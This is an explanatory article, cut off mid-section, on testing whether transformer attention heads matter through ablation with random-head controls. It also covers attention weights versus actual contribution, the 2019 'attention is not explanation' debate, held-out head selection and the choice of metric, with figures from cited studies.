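# Testing whether attention heads matter: ablation and random-head controls

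## What an attention head does and what removing it tests

Attention-head ablation tests whether particular parts of a language model do what researchers think they do. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from earlier words of a text to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to try out methods, has 144 heads, and larger models can have thousands. Researchers can see which words each head draws on, and the pattern often suggests what the head does. For example, one head may seem to link verbs to their objects, and another to find the last place where a name occurred. To test such a hypothesis by ablation, researchers replace the head's contribution with a value that lacks the relevant information, run the rest of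 the model as before, and measure how much worse the model does. A random-head control repeats the procedure with randomly chosen heads to measure how much damage removing any heads would do.

### From tokens to the head output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because the stream does no computing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it. A layer has two parts, the attention heads and a small network (the MLP) that treats each position separately, so only the heads can move information between tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the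 sum at the final position into a probability for every token that might come next.

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the residual-stream vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query and the keys fix where the information comes from. For the current position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides these numbers by a constant and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The shares are the attention weights. The values fix what information travels, and the head output at position i is

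hᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the head gives to token j when it computes its output for position i, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, and the sum runs over all positions the head can see. W_O is the head's own slice of the output projection, the matrix that converts the results of a layer's heads into a vector the size of the residual stream. If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on one token, its output is very nearly that token's value vector multiplied by W_O. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so in their version W_O stands on the left.)

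Computer code usually joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the long vector by one big matrix. In GPT-2 small, the vector holds twelve results of 64 numbers each, and the matrix is 768 by 768. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into twelve slices, multiplying each head's result by its own slice and adding the twelve answers gives the same product. The whole method depends on this, because it means that ablating one head changes one term in a sum and leaves the other heads' contributions in that layer unchanged. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so the damage from an ablation includes any errors that arise there because information those layers normally use is missing.

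### An example: the induction head

The best-known kind of head with a recognisable function is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" puts most of its attention weight on "sat", the token after the first "cat", and its output raises the model's score for "sat" as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by these two properties, which it calls prefix matching and copying, and requires a head to show both on a repeated sequence of random tokens. With random tokens, the model cannot rely on learned associations between words, such as "cat" and "sat".

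An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" then contains information about "cat" that the induction head's query can match. Removing the earlier head also stops the induction head from copying, even though the earlier head does not directly affect the prediction. A large drop in performance after an ablation therefore shows that the model was relying on a head's output, but not what it used that output for.

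### The test in one formula

Call the set of removed heads S, and let M be any score on which higher is better, measured on the same examples both times. Then

effect of S = M(intact model) − M(model with S ablated)

The effect is positive if the model does worse without the heads and negative if it does better. The target heads, T, are the heads that the finding under test identifies. The test compares the effect of removing T with the effects of removing many random sets of the same size.

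The formula takes a set of heads because the effects of removing heads individually don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing them together. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the example of two components that do the same job, where removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect.

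Testing whether particular heads matter requires comparing the effect of removing them with the effect of removing random heads. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a task correctly. Its accuracy falls to 60% without eight target heads, a drop of 30 points, and to 85% on average without eight random heads, a drop of 5. The 30-point drop alone wouldn't show that the target heads are unusual, because removing any eight heads might lower accuracy by that much. The 5-point drop alone would show only that removing eight typical heads has little effect on accuracy. Together, the two results suggest that the target heads contribute far more to the task than eight typical heads do.

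In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to tell whether four letters repeat a pair, as X H X H does. The intact model scored 91.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest prefix matching lowered the score by 31.6 points, while ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it by 5.4 points.

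An average loss of 5 points can still mislead if the random sets differ widely. If removing one set in ten lowers accuracy by 40 points, a 30-point loss from removing the target heads is not unusual. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports such a case. Removing one suspect head from a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.8% to 1.4%. Of the three random heads from early layers used for comparison, two made almost no difference when removed (a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 1.8), but the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The paper rightly draws no conclusion from the experiment, because three random heads are too few to show how rare such a large loss is. It also did not check whether the model had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to write its answer in the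 expected format.

Drawing many random groups of heads shows how much their effects vary. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) scored GPT-2 small on a copying task by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word, measured in nats. Removing the five target heads one at a time lowered this score by 0.412 nats on average. Huang then drew 1,000 random groups of five heads and averaged their single-head effects in the same way. The mean drop was 0.029 nats, 90% of the groups fell between −0.033 and 0.113, and none reached 0.412. Removing a typical target head reduced the probability of the correct word by about a third, while removing a random head reduced it by about 3%.

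In practice the test takes six steps, and an error in an early one spoils all that follow.

1. State the claim: which heads, what they supposedly do, on which inputs, and which score should fall if the claim is true.
2. Choose the target heads by a rule, using examples that stay out of the final measurement.
3. Choose the measure, for instance accuracy or the log-probability of the correct answer.
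4. Remove the target heads, usually by putting their average output in place of the actual one (mean ablation), and compute the effect.
5. Do the same to many random sets of equal size and keep every result, so that the spread survives as well as the average.
6. Read the outcome: see where the target effect falls among the random ones, and check what else the removal damaged.

### Where the method came from

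The systematic removal of attention heads began with two 2019 studies of pruning, which makes a network smaller by cutting parts out. Both studies worked mainly on translation models with a design that GPT-style models have since replaced. Their numbers are now of historical interest, but the puzzle they raised is the reason for random-head controls.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a trained model by multiplying their outputs by 0 instead of 1, without retraining. Their larger model translated English into French and scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations. Its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had 96 heads. When they removed these one at a time, removing only eight of them made a statistically significant difference, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved.

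They then reduced whole layers to their single best head. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last layer of the attention that links the translation to the source sentence, it lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. Finally, they removed heads from across the model in order of estimated importance, starting with the least important. The translation model lost about 20% of its heads before the damage became noticeable, and BERT, which they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lost about 40%. Beyond that point performance fell sharply. These experiments show that most heads can be removed individually, but that the majority must stay when heads are removed together. Readers often miss this distinction and conclude that a transformer can do without most of its heads at once.

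Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, began from what the heads seemed to be doing. In the 48-head encoder of an English–Russian model they found positional heads, which put their largest weight on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations such as that between a verb and its subject, and one head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. To see which of these the model needed, they gave every head a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The encoder managed with 10 of its 48 heads at a cost of 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, an easier kind of text, it managed with 4 at a cost of 0.25. The heads with a recognisable function were the last to go. (Kadem and Zheng report that positional heads came out among the least important in this study. The study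 itself found the opposite.)

That is a far larger cut than Michel and colleagues achieved, mainly because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while removing its heads. The remaining heads could take over lost functions, and some did, with positional heads starting to follow grammatical relations as well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes this design from one that holds all other heads fixed. Holding them fixed shows how much the existing model relies on a head, and studies of that kind have mostly found little connection between a head's importance and a readable attention pattern. Letting the other heads adapt gives a more hopeful picture, but the heads that remain may no longer correspond to the original ones. From here on, "ablation" means removing a head while holding the others fixed.

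Even if most heads are dispensable, a visible drop in score isn't necessarily meaningful, so an ablation still needs a random-head control. Eight of Michel and colleagues' 96 encoder heads changed the score when removed individually, so a random set of eight heads from that encoder would contain at least one of them about half the time. The tolerance for single removals also does not carry over to larger sets, so researchers cannot infer the usual drop from removing eight heads, or eighty, from the drop caused by removing one.

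More recent work shows how much the effect of removing heads depends on which ones are removed. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) used learned gates to switch off 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads while keeping the model's own weights frozen. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. When they switched off 729 randomly chosen heads instead, it rose to 146.82, averaged over five draws.

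They were mainly interested in text that models reproduce word for word from their training data. In Pythia-2.8B, another of their models, they switched off 396 of 1,024 heads and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 memorised passages. It reproduced only 4,770 of them. This drop alone doesn't show where memorised text is stored, because switching off 396 random heads lowered the count slightly further, to 4,661. Removing the random heads also raised perplexity from 7.56 to 18.30, and a model that badly damaged loses its training text along with its other abilities. Removing the chosen heads, by contrast, left the model predicting ordinary text as well as before, with a perplexity of 7.32.

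## Why attention scores alone do not show that a head matters

A head's attention weights only partly determine its effect on the model's answer. The head multiplies each weight by a vector that may be long or short, and later layers may or may not use the result. Claims about a head usually start from its weights because a heatmap shows which tokens the head draws on.

### Weight and contribution

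The head output is a sum with one term for each token the head can see. The length of token j's term is

‖aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖vⱼ W_O‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector and vⱼ W_O is the token's value vector after projection. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose projected value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose projected value vector has length 5. The heavily weighted token contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the other contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. On a heatmap, the head would seem to ignore the token that supplies most of its output.

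In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of projected value vectors on 992 Wikipedia passages. They used BERT, an older model in which every token can attend to the whole text. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, so for most tokens the weight was a fair guide to the contribution. The lengths varied far more in some heads, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most uneven one.

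The weights were most misleading for punctuation and for the special tokens that mark the start of a passage and the end of each paragraph. These tokens received very large weights but contributed little, because their projected value vectors tended to be short where the weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the token that ends a paragraph, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

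A token that collects attention while carrying little content is called an attention sink. One explanation for sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. If it attends to a token with a short value vector, it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019 that BERT uses the paragraph marker this way, and found that changing the weights on it barely affected the model's predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured fit that explanation.

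In models that generate text, the first token of the prompt often acts as an attention sink. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They stopped the 100 heads with the most attention on the first token from attending to any text. On questions that the model could answer from the text alone, the probability of the correct answer fell by only 0.012. It fell by 0.415 when they did the same to the 100 heads with the most attention on text.

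Ranking heads by weight times length, as Kobayashi and colleagues propose, removes most of the distortion from sinks. In a German–English translation model, this measure also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone did. But it ignores direction, so two terms of length 0.5 count in full even when they point in opposite directions and sum to zero. A head can also score high by adding the same long vector to every text, which gives later layers no information about the particular text they are processing.

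### What later layers do with the output

Even a large output vector from a head may have no effect on the answer. The model's score for each next token depends on how far the final residual stream points in that token's direction, so a vector at right angles to all of those directions changes no score directly. It could still matter through later heads, but each of them uses only part of the stream. In GPT-2 small, a head's query, key and value matrices each turn 768 numbers into 64, so many directions in the stream have no effect on a given head. Another component may also offset the head's output by adding a vector that points the opposite way. Attention weights don't show any of this, because the head computes them before its output reaches the stream.

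Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) measured which verdict each head pushed towards in a 12-layer classifier that flags prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model's instructions. They took the dot product of each head's output with the direction that separates the verdicts "injection" and "benign". Some heads pushed towards one verdict and some towards the other, so the decision depended on the balance between them. The same head could also push towards different verdicts on different prompts.

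They then removed the six heads that ranked highest on a score combining this push with the size of the head's contribution. F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by only 0.014 for the heads most active when the model caught an attack and by 0.009 for those most active when it correctly passed a harmless prompt. Removing the attack-related heads also led the model to pass 50 more harmless prompts, as one would expect if those heads had been working against others. But Bouger and colleagues did not remove random heads for comparison, so these small drops cannot show that the chosen heads are special. Their results also concern heads that offset one another in the final sum, and do not show later layers erasing what an earlier head added.

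### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about attention weights took place in 2019 and was about models that are now largely out of use. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that process a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors, which the model uses to produce its answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions about news stories and recognising diagnoses in hospital records. Researchers often presented the attention weights of such models as showing which words had led to the answer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that, if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different answers.

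"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reports only weak agreement between attention weights and other measures of a word's importance in BiLSTM text classifiers. One such measure was the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a word changed slightly. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the figure for film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the difference because it mixes information from the whole text into every vector, so a large weight on one word's position may reflect information from other words.

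Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a trained model's prediction. They kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found weights almost as different as the measure allows. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both, on a scale where 0 means negative. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

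In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) zeroed attention weights instead of rearranging them. Some of their classifiers ended in an attention layer over the sentences of a text, usually ten or fewer. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random sentence's weight. Zeroing the largest weight usually changed the output more, but in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither change affected the model's decision.

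They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of attention often changed it sooner than removing them in random order, but ordering by gradient worked better still. In every model that mixed context into its vectors, the gradient order changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models that processed each word separately, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

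Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but disputed their experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of its parameters. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) raises the same objection, that nobody would rely on the alternative weights as an explanation because the model never produces them.

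Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible. This worked on all four datasets they tried, though the weights usually differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that saw each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights evidently held useful information about which words mattered. (On records of anaemia, the two models' weights did equally well.)

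"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether models needed learned attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On news topics, F1 was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights made little difference on that task. On diabetes records, learned weights raised F1 from 0.706 to 0.775.

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention weights, but they also showed that the earlier experiments had exaggerated how easily this happens. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train models that make the same predictions with different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

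The 2019 results concern which input words led to a prediction, whereas a head ablation tests whether the model relies on a particular head. The answers to these two questions can differ. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, the learned weights are weak evidence of which words matter, but the model may still need the average that the head computes. A head's weights may also accurately show where its output comes from even though the model would do just as well without that head. These results therefore don't establish that attention heads are unimportant. Serrano and Smith also did not test models with several heads per layer.

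The problem of mixed information does occur in transformers too. In the induction-head example, a heatmap would show the attention on "sat" but not the information about "cat" that caused it.

### Twelve ways to score the same heads

Kadir and Sonntag more recently tested this on individual heads in a transformer. Several research groups have looked for "visual heads" in models that answer questions about pictures, usually by ranking heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag examined how far the result depends on the details of such a score, and whether the model needs the heads it selects.

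They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures and asked about one of them. A head's score was the total attention weight it gave to that picture's tokens, averaged over examples and over the tokens doing the attending:

score of a head = mean over examples of (1/|Q|) Σᵢ∈Q Σⱼ∈T aᵢⱼ

Here T is the set of image tokens in the relevant picture, and Q is the set of tokens from which the researchers measure attention. Q could be the last token of the prompt, the question's tokens, or the tokens of the model's answer. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). The strips contained either comic panels or photographs. Three choices of Q, two kinds of question and two kinds of picture make 12 scores. For each score, Kadir and Sonntag took the 100 highest-ranked heads, about 9% of the model's total.

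Two sets of 100 heads chosen from random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap fell to 84 heads when the images switched between comics and photographs, 55 when the kind of question changed, and 49 when attention was measured from different tokens. The two least similar of the 12 sets shared only 26 heads. Which heads are listed as a model's visual heads therefore depends heavily on choices that a reader may never notice.

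To find out which sets the model needed, they blocked each set of heads from attending to any image token and asked the model what a photograph showed, giving it four options. With no heads blocked, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.995. The table lists the result for each set next to the average share of attention its heads gave to image tokens.

| How the score was computed | Attention to image (comics / photos) | Probability of correct answer after blocking (comics / photos) |
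|---|---|---|
| Position question, last prompt token | 18.8% / 17.8% | 0.996 / 0.995 |
| Position question, answer tokens | 17.4% / 17.5% | 0.973 / 0.956 |
| Position question, question tokens | 18.7% / 19.5% | 0.967 / 0.960 |
| Object question, last prompt token | 24.2% / 24.3% | 0.990 / 0.987 |
| Object question, answer tokens | 18.8% / 17.7% | 0.963 / 0.984 |
| Object question, question tokens | 17.2% / 16.5% | 0.885 / 0.883 |

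Blocking the two sets of heads with the most attention on images made almost no difference, while blocking the two with the least did the most damage. Blocking the 100 heads in the whole model that attended most to images also had no measurable effect. However, Kadir and Sonntag measured each head's share of attention on images from the last prompt token, on unrelated pictures, so a head that attends to an image mainly from the question tokens could get a low figure.

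A further experiment suggests why the choice of token matters so much. Blocking the most important set had its full effect when the block applied only to the question and answer-option tokens, but no effect when it applied only to the last token. Information from the picture seems to reach the question tokens first and pass from them to the last token, so the last token's own attention to the picture is largely redundant.

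Kadir and Sonntag compared each set of heads with layer-matched controls, which are random sets with the same number of heads from each layer. They measured necessity as the fall in the correct answer's probability, minus the fall when the photograph showed none of the options. All four sets chosen from the question tokens and three of the four chosen from the answer tokens scored higher than all 20 of their random sets, but none of the four chosen from the last token did.

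The two sets with the largest effects, 0.116 and 0.126, were compared with 250 random sets, whose effects averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. Only these two results remain significant after a correction for testing 12 sets. The other ten sets were compared with only 20 random sets, which is too few for an effect of any size to pass the correction.

In a harder version of the test, the model saw four photographs in a grid, and the researchers hid either the relevant photograph or another one from the chosen heads. Comparing the two cancels out any general harm from hiding a photograph. The eight sets of heads chosen from question or answer tokens produced 25% to 53% of the largest possible effect, while the sets chosen from the last token produced at most 1%.

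A score that fails to identify heads that matter in one model may identify them in another. The effect of the heads chosen with object questions and question tokens reappeared in two other Qwen models, at less than half the size. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, one set chosen from the last token also had a larger effect than all 20 of its random sets, and in Qwen3.5-9B such a set had as large an effect as the others.

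Kadir and Sonntag also tried to steer the model by forcing heads to attend to one photograph in a grid and ignore the other three. They measured how much more probable the correct answer became when they steered towards the right photograph instead of a wrong one. None of the 12 sets of heads did significantly better than its layer-matched random sets. The set that had mattered most in the blocking test scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with just one could have made the chosen heads look excellent or useless. Two earlier 2026 papers on visual heads, one based on steering and one on blocking, each used a single random set.

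The steering result may be due partly to the strength of the intervention, which adds 10,000 to the attention scores before the softmax, completely overriding the heads' normal behaviour. In a small trial that added only 3, the two sets of heads with the largest blocking effects scored 0.869 and 0.789, well above all their random sets. This justifies further work, but five random sets for each are too few to establish a finding.

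Blocking a head's attention to an image is also different from ablating the head. The blocked heads could still attend to text and add the result to the residual stream, so the experiment measures how much the model needs the image information that passes through them. Ablation would remove their whole output and probably do wider damage. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped the most important set of 100 heads from attending to text, the probability of the correct answer on text-only questions fell by 0.645. Ablating those heads could therefore lower the score on picture questions for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

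### Using attention scores to choose heads

Attention scores are still a good way to find heads worth testing. One pass through the model gives the weights of every head, but ablating heads one at a time in a model with 1,024 heads takes 1,024 more passes over the same examples. Testing every pair would take more than 500,000. With a score to select the target heads, researchers only need to ablate that set and its random controls. Kadir and Sonntag used scores based on the question tokens to find heads that mattered far more than random ones, and Crosbie and Shutova found influential heads in Llama-3-8B by ranking attention patterns.

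Small changes to how attention is scored can replace half the heads on a shortlist, so anyone who reports one needs to state the prompts, the data and the tokens from which they measured attention. It also helps to leave out attention sinks, or to multiply the attention weights by the lengths of the projected value vectors, before ranking the heads.

A head can matter even if its attention score is low. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that would rank near the bottom by prefix matching, because it attends to the previous token.

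## Stating the claim, choosing the heads and choosing the measure

If researchers choose the claim, the heads or the measure after seeing the results, they can often find a combination that makes the heads look important.

### What to claim

Huang sorts claims about model components into five levels, from correlation to a known mechanism. The table applies them to an induction head.

| Level | Claim about an induction head | Evidence needed |
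|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head attends to the token after an earlier match when the model copies correctly | Attention weights and answers from the intact model |
| Decodable information | The head's output identifies the token that the model should copy | A classifier that can name the token from the head's output on new texts |
| Effect under intervention | Removing the head makes the model copy worse | Ablation on held-out data, with a larger effect than random heads have |
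| Task-specific effect | Removing the head harms copying more than other tasks | The same ablation on other tasks, again compared with random heads |
| Known mechanism | The head finds the earlier match and copies what followed it | Experiments that change what the head reads or writes and correctly predict the new answer |

Evidence for one level does not establish the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a classifier may find information in a model's internal vectors that the model never uses. A later level can also hold without the earlier one. If a head's output is the same for every text, it contains nothing to decode, but replacing it with zeros can still damage the model.

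An ablation with random-head controls can reach the third level, where Huang places her result. Her five heads reliably affect copying. She does not claim that they compute it, and her evidence that they affect copying more than other tasks was inconsistent.

Researchers often word their conclusions more strongly than this. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, researchers find that an ablation changes a model's answers and say they have found "the" circuit for a task (the set of components and connections that carry it out together), although another circuit might do the same job. Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so their figure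 is about wording and does not mean that half the findings are false.

The claim "these heads matter for copying" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the inputs or the score. A testable version is that, on sequences that repeat four common words, removing these five heads lowers the log-probability of the last word by more than removing random heads does.

### Necessity and sufficiency

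Removing heads tests whether the model needs them for a behaviour, but not whether they are enough to produce it. To test sufficiency, researchers usually run the model on an input where the behaviour is absent and replace the heads' outputs with those from an input where it is present. They call this activation patching.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two simple circuits to show that ablation and restoration can give different results about which heads matter. In the first circuit, a later component gives the right answer only if heads A and B both supply their information. Removing either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so restoring heads one at a time would miss both. In the second circuit, the later component needs information from just one of the two heads. Restoring either head brings the behaviour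 back, but removing only one does no harm, so ablating heads one at a time would miss both.

Restoration can also hide the contribution of earlier components. In another of their invented examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects both words. The test therefore makes the attention head look unnecessary, although removing it from the original run would stop the model from predicting "Prize".

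A stricter test of sufficiency leaves the circuit alone and ablates everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that restored information can still travel through connections outside the circuit, but ablating the rest of the model prevents this. They re-examined a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, had found that it kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median percentage rose well above 100%, so the isolated circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The percentage therefore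 means little without a precise description of what the researchers replaced.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of results: ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, restoring it brings the behaviour back, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect holds on new examples. The weaker claim that a set of heads matters needs only the ablation and its controls. Joshi and colleagues reserve the word "necessary" for claims about a particular input, which must also specify what stays fixed when the component is removed. An ablation averaged over many examples shows only that performance usually drops without the heads.

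### Choosing the heads without favouring the result

Choosing heads and testing them on the same examples can make useless heads look important. Suppose a model has 144 heads and none of them matters for a task. A researcher removes each head in turn and measures the effect on 100 examples. The estimated effects vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.05 nats. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the five largest estimates will be around 0.13, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, with an average of 0.11. Each would pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level if the researcher had tested only that head.

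A random-head control on the same examples makes the mistake look more convincing. If a set's effect is the average of its single-head effects, as in Huang's experiment, none of the roughly 481 million possible sets of five heads can have a larger estimated effect than the chosen five, because the researcher picked the heads with the largest estimates. On 100 new examples, however, the expected average effect of the same five heads is zero. Typical estimates might be 0.04, −0.06, 0.02, −0.03 and 0.05, which average 0.004.

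The solution is to choose the heads on one half of the data and measure both the target heads and the random heads on the other half. Huang split her 200 examples this way before computing any effects. The 144 heads ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974, which would be very unlikely if the ranking were mostly noise. The split is worthwhile even when some heads do matter, because the top heads' effects tend to look larger on the data used to pick them.

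Researchers also need to fix the ranking score and the number of heads in advance. If they try sets of 5, 10 and 20 heads on the test half and report the best result, they are using the test half for selection. To compare several options fairly, they need a third set of examples. For example, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts to find circuits, score them and check their behaviour.

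Held-out examples usually follow the same template as the examples used to select the heads, so the result may not apply to other kinds of prompt. For example, Kadir and Sonntag's lists of visual heads were stable across random halves of the data but not across kinds of question.

The choice of heads can also be unstable, even when the test is unbiased. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change slightly. They used three standard tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and used every dataset to find a circuit. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. It averaged 0.561,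 which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts, the average was about 0.8. Drawing with repeats leaves out more than a third of the original examples on average, which may account for part of the gap.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much a connection's effect varies between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the mean, but averaging over 100 independent inputs would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean. However, they used faster, approximate methods to find circuits, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean for the method they examined most closely. Measuring every head's effect exactly by ablation avoids the extra noise from approximation, but a slight change in the data can still swap the fifth and sixth heads on a list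 if their effects are nearly equal.

Their most striking result came from one version of Llama, where changing the search settings produced circuits for the John-and-Mary task with very little overlap. One had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But these circuits contained just 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Because they were poor accounts of the model's behaviour, their low overlap is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

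Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Researchers who have saved each head's effect on each example can run a similar check without rerunning the model. They can resample the discovery examples, repeat the selection and report how often each target head is chosen.

### Choosing the measure

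The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of examples on which the model ranks the correct answer first. Log-probability records how much probability the correct answer receives. The logit difference compares the correct answer with a particular wrong one. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and

logit difference = z_correct − z_wrong = ln(p_correct / p_wrong)

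where z is a logit and p a probability. Finally, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens before and after the ablation:

KL = Σₜ p_intact(t) ln(p_intact(t) / p_ablated(t))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, the main competing answer 0.03 and one other token 0.02. The table compares three possible ablations.

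| Probabilities after ablation (right, rival, other) | Fall in accuracy | Fall in log-probability (nats) | Fall in logit difference | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0.46 | 2.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.60, 0.019, 0.381 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0 | −0.04 | −1.83 | 0.04 |

Accuracy is unchanged in all three cases because the right answer still comes first. In the first two, the right answer's log-probability falls from ln 0.95 = −0.05 to ln 0.60 = −0.51, a drop of 0.46 nats. The logit difference falls in the first case, where the model has become less able to choose between the right answer and its rival. It stays the same in the second, where both answers have lost probability in the same proportion, as might happen if the ablated heads made names in general more likely. Whether the second case counts as damage depends on the claim being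 tested.

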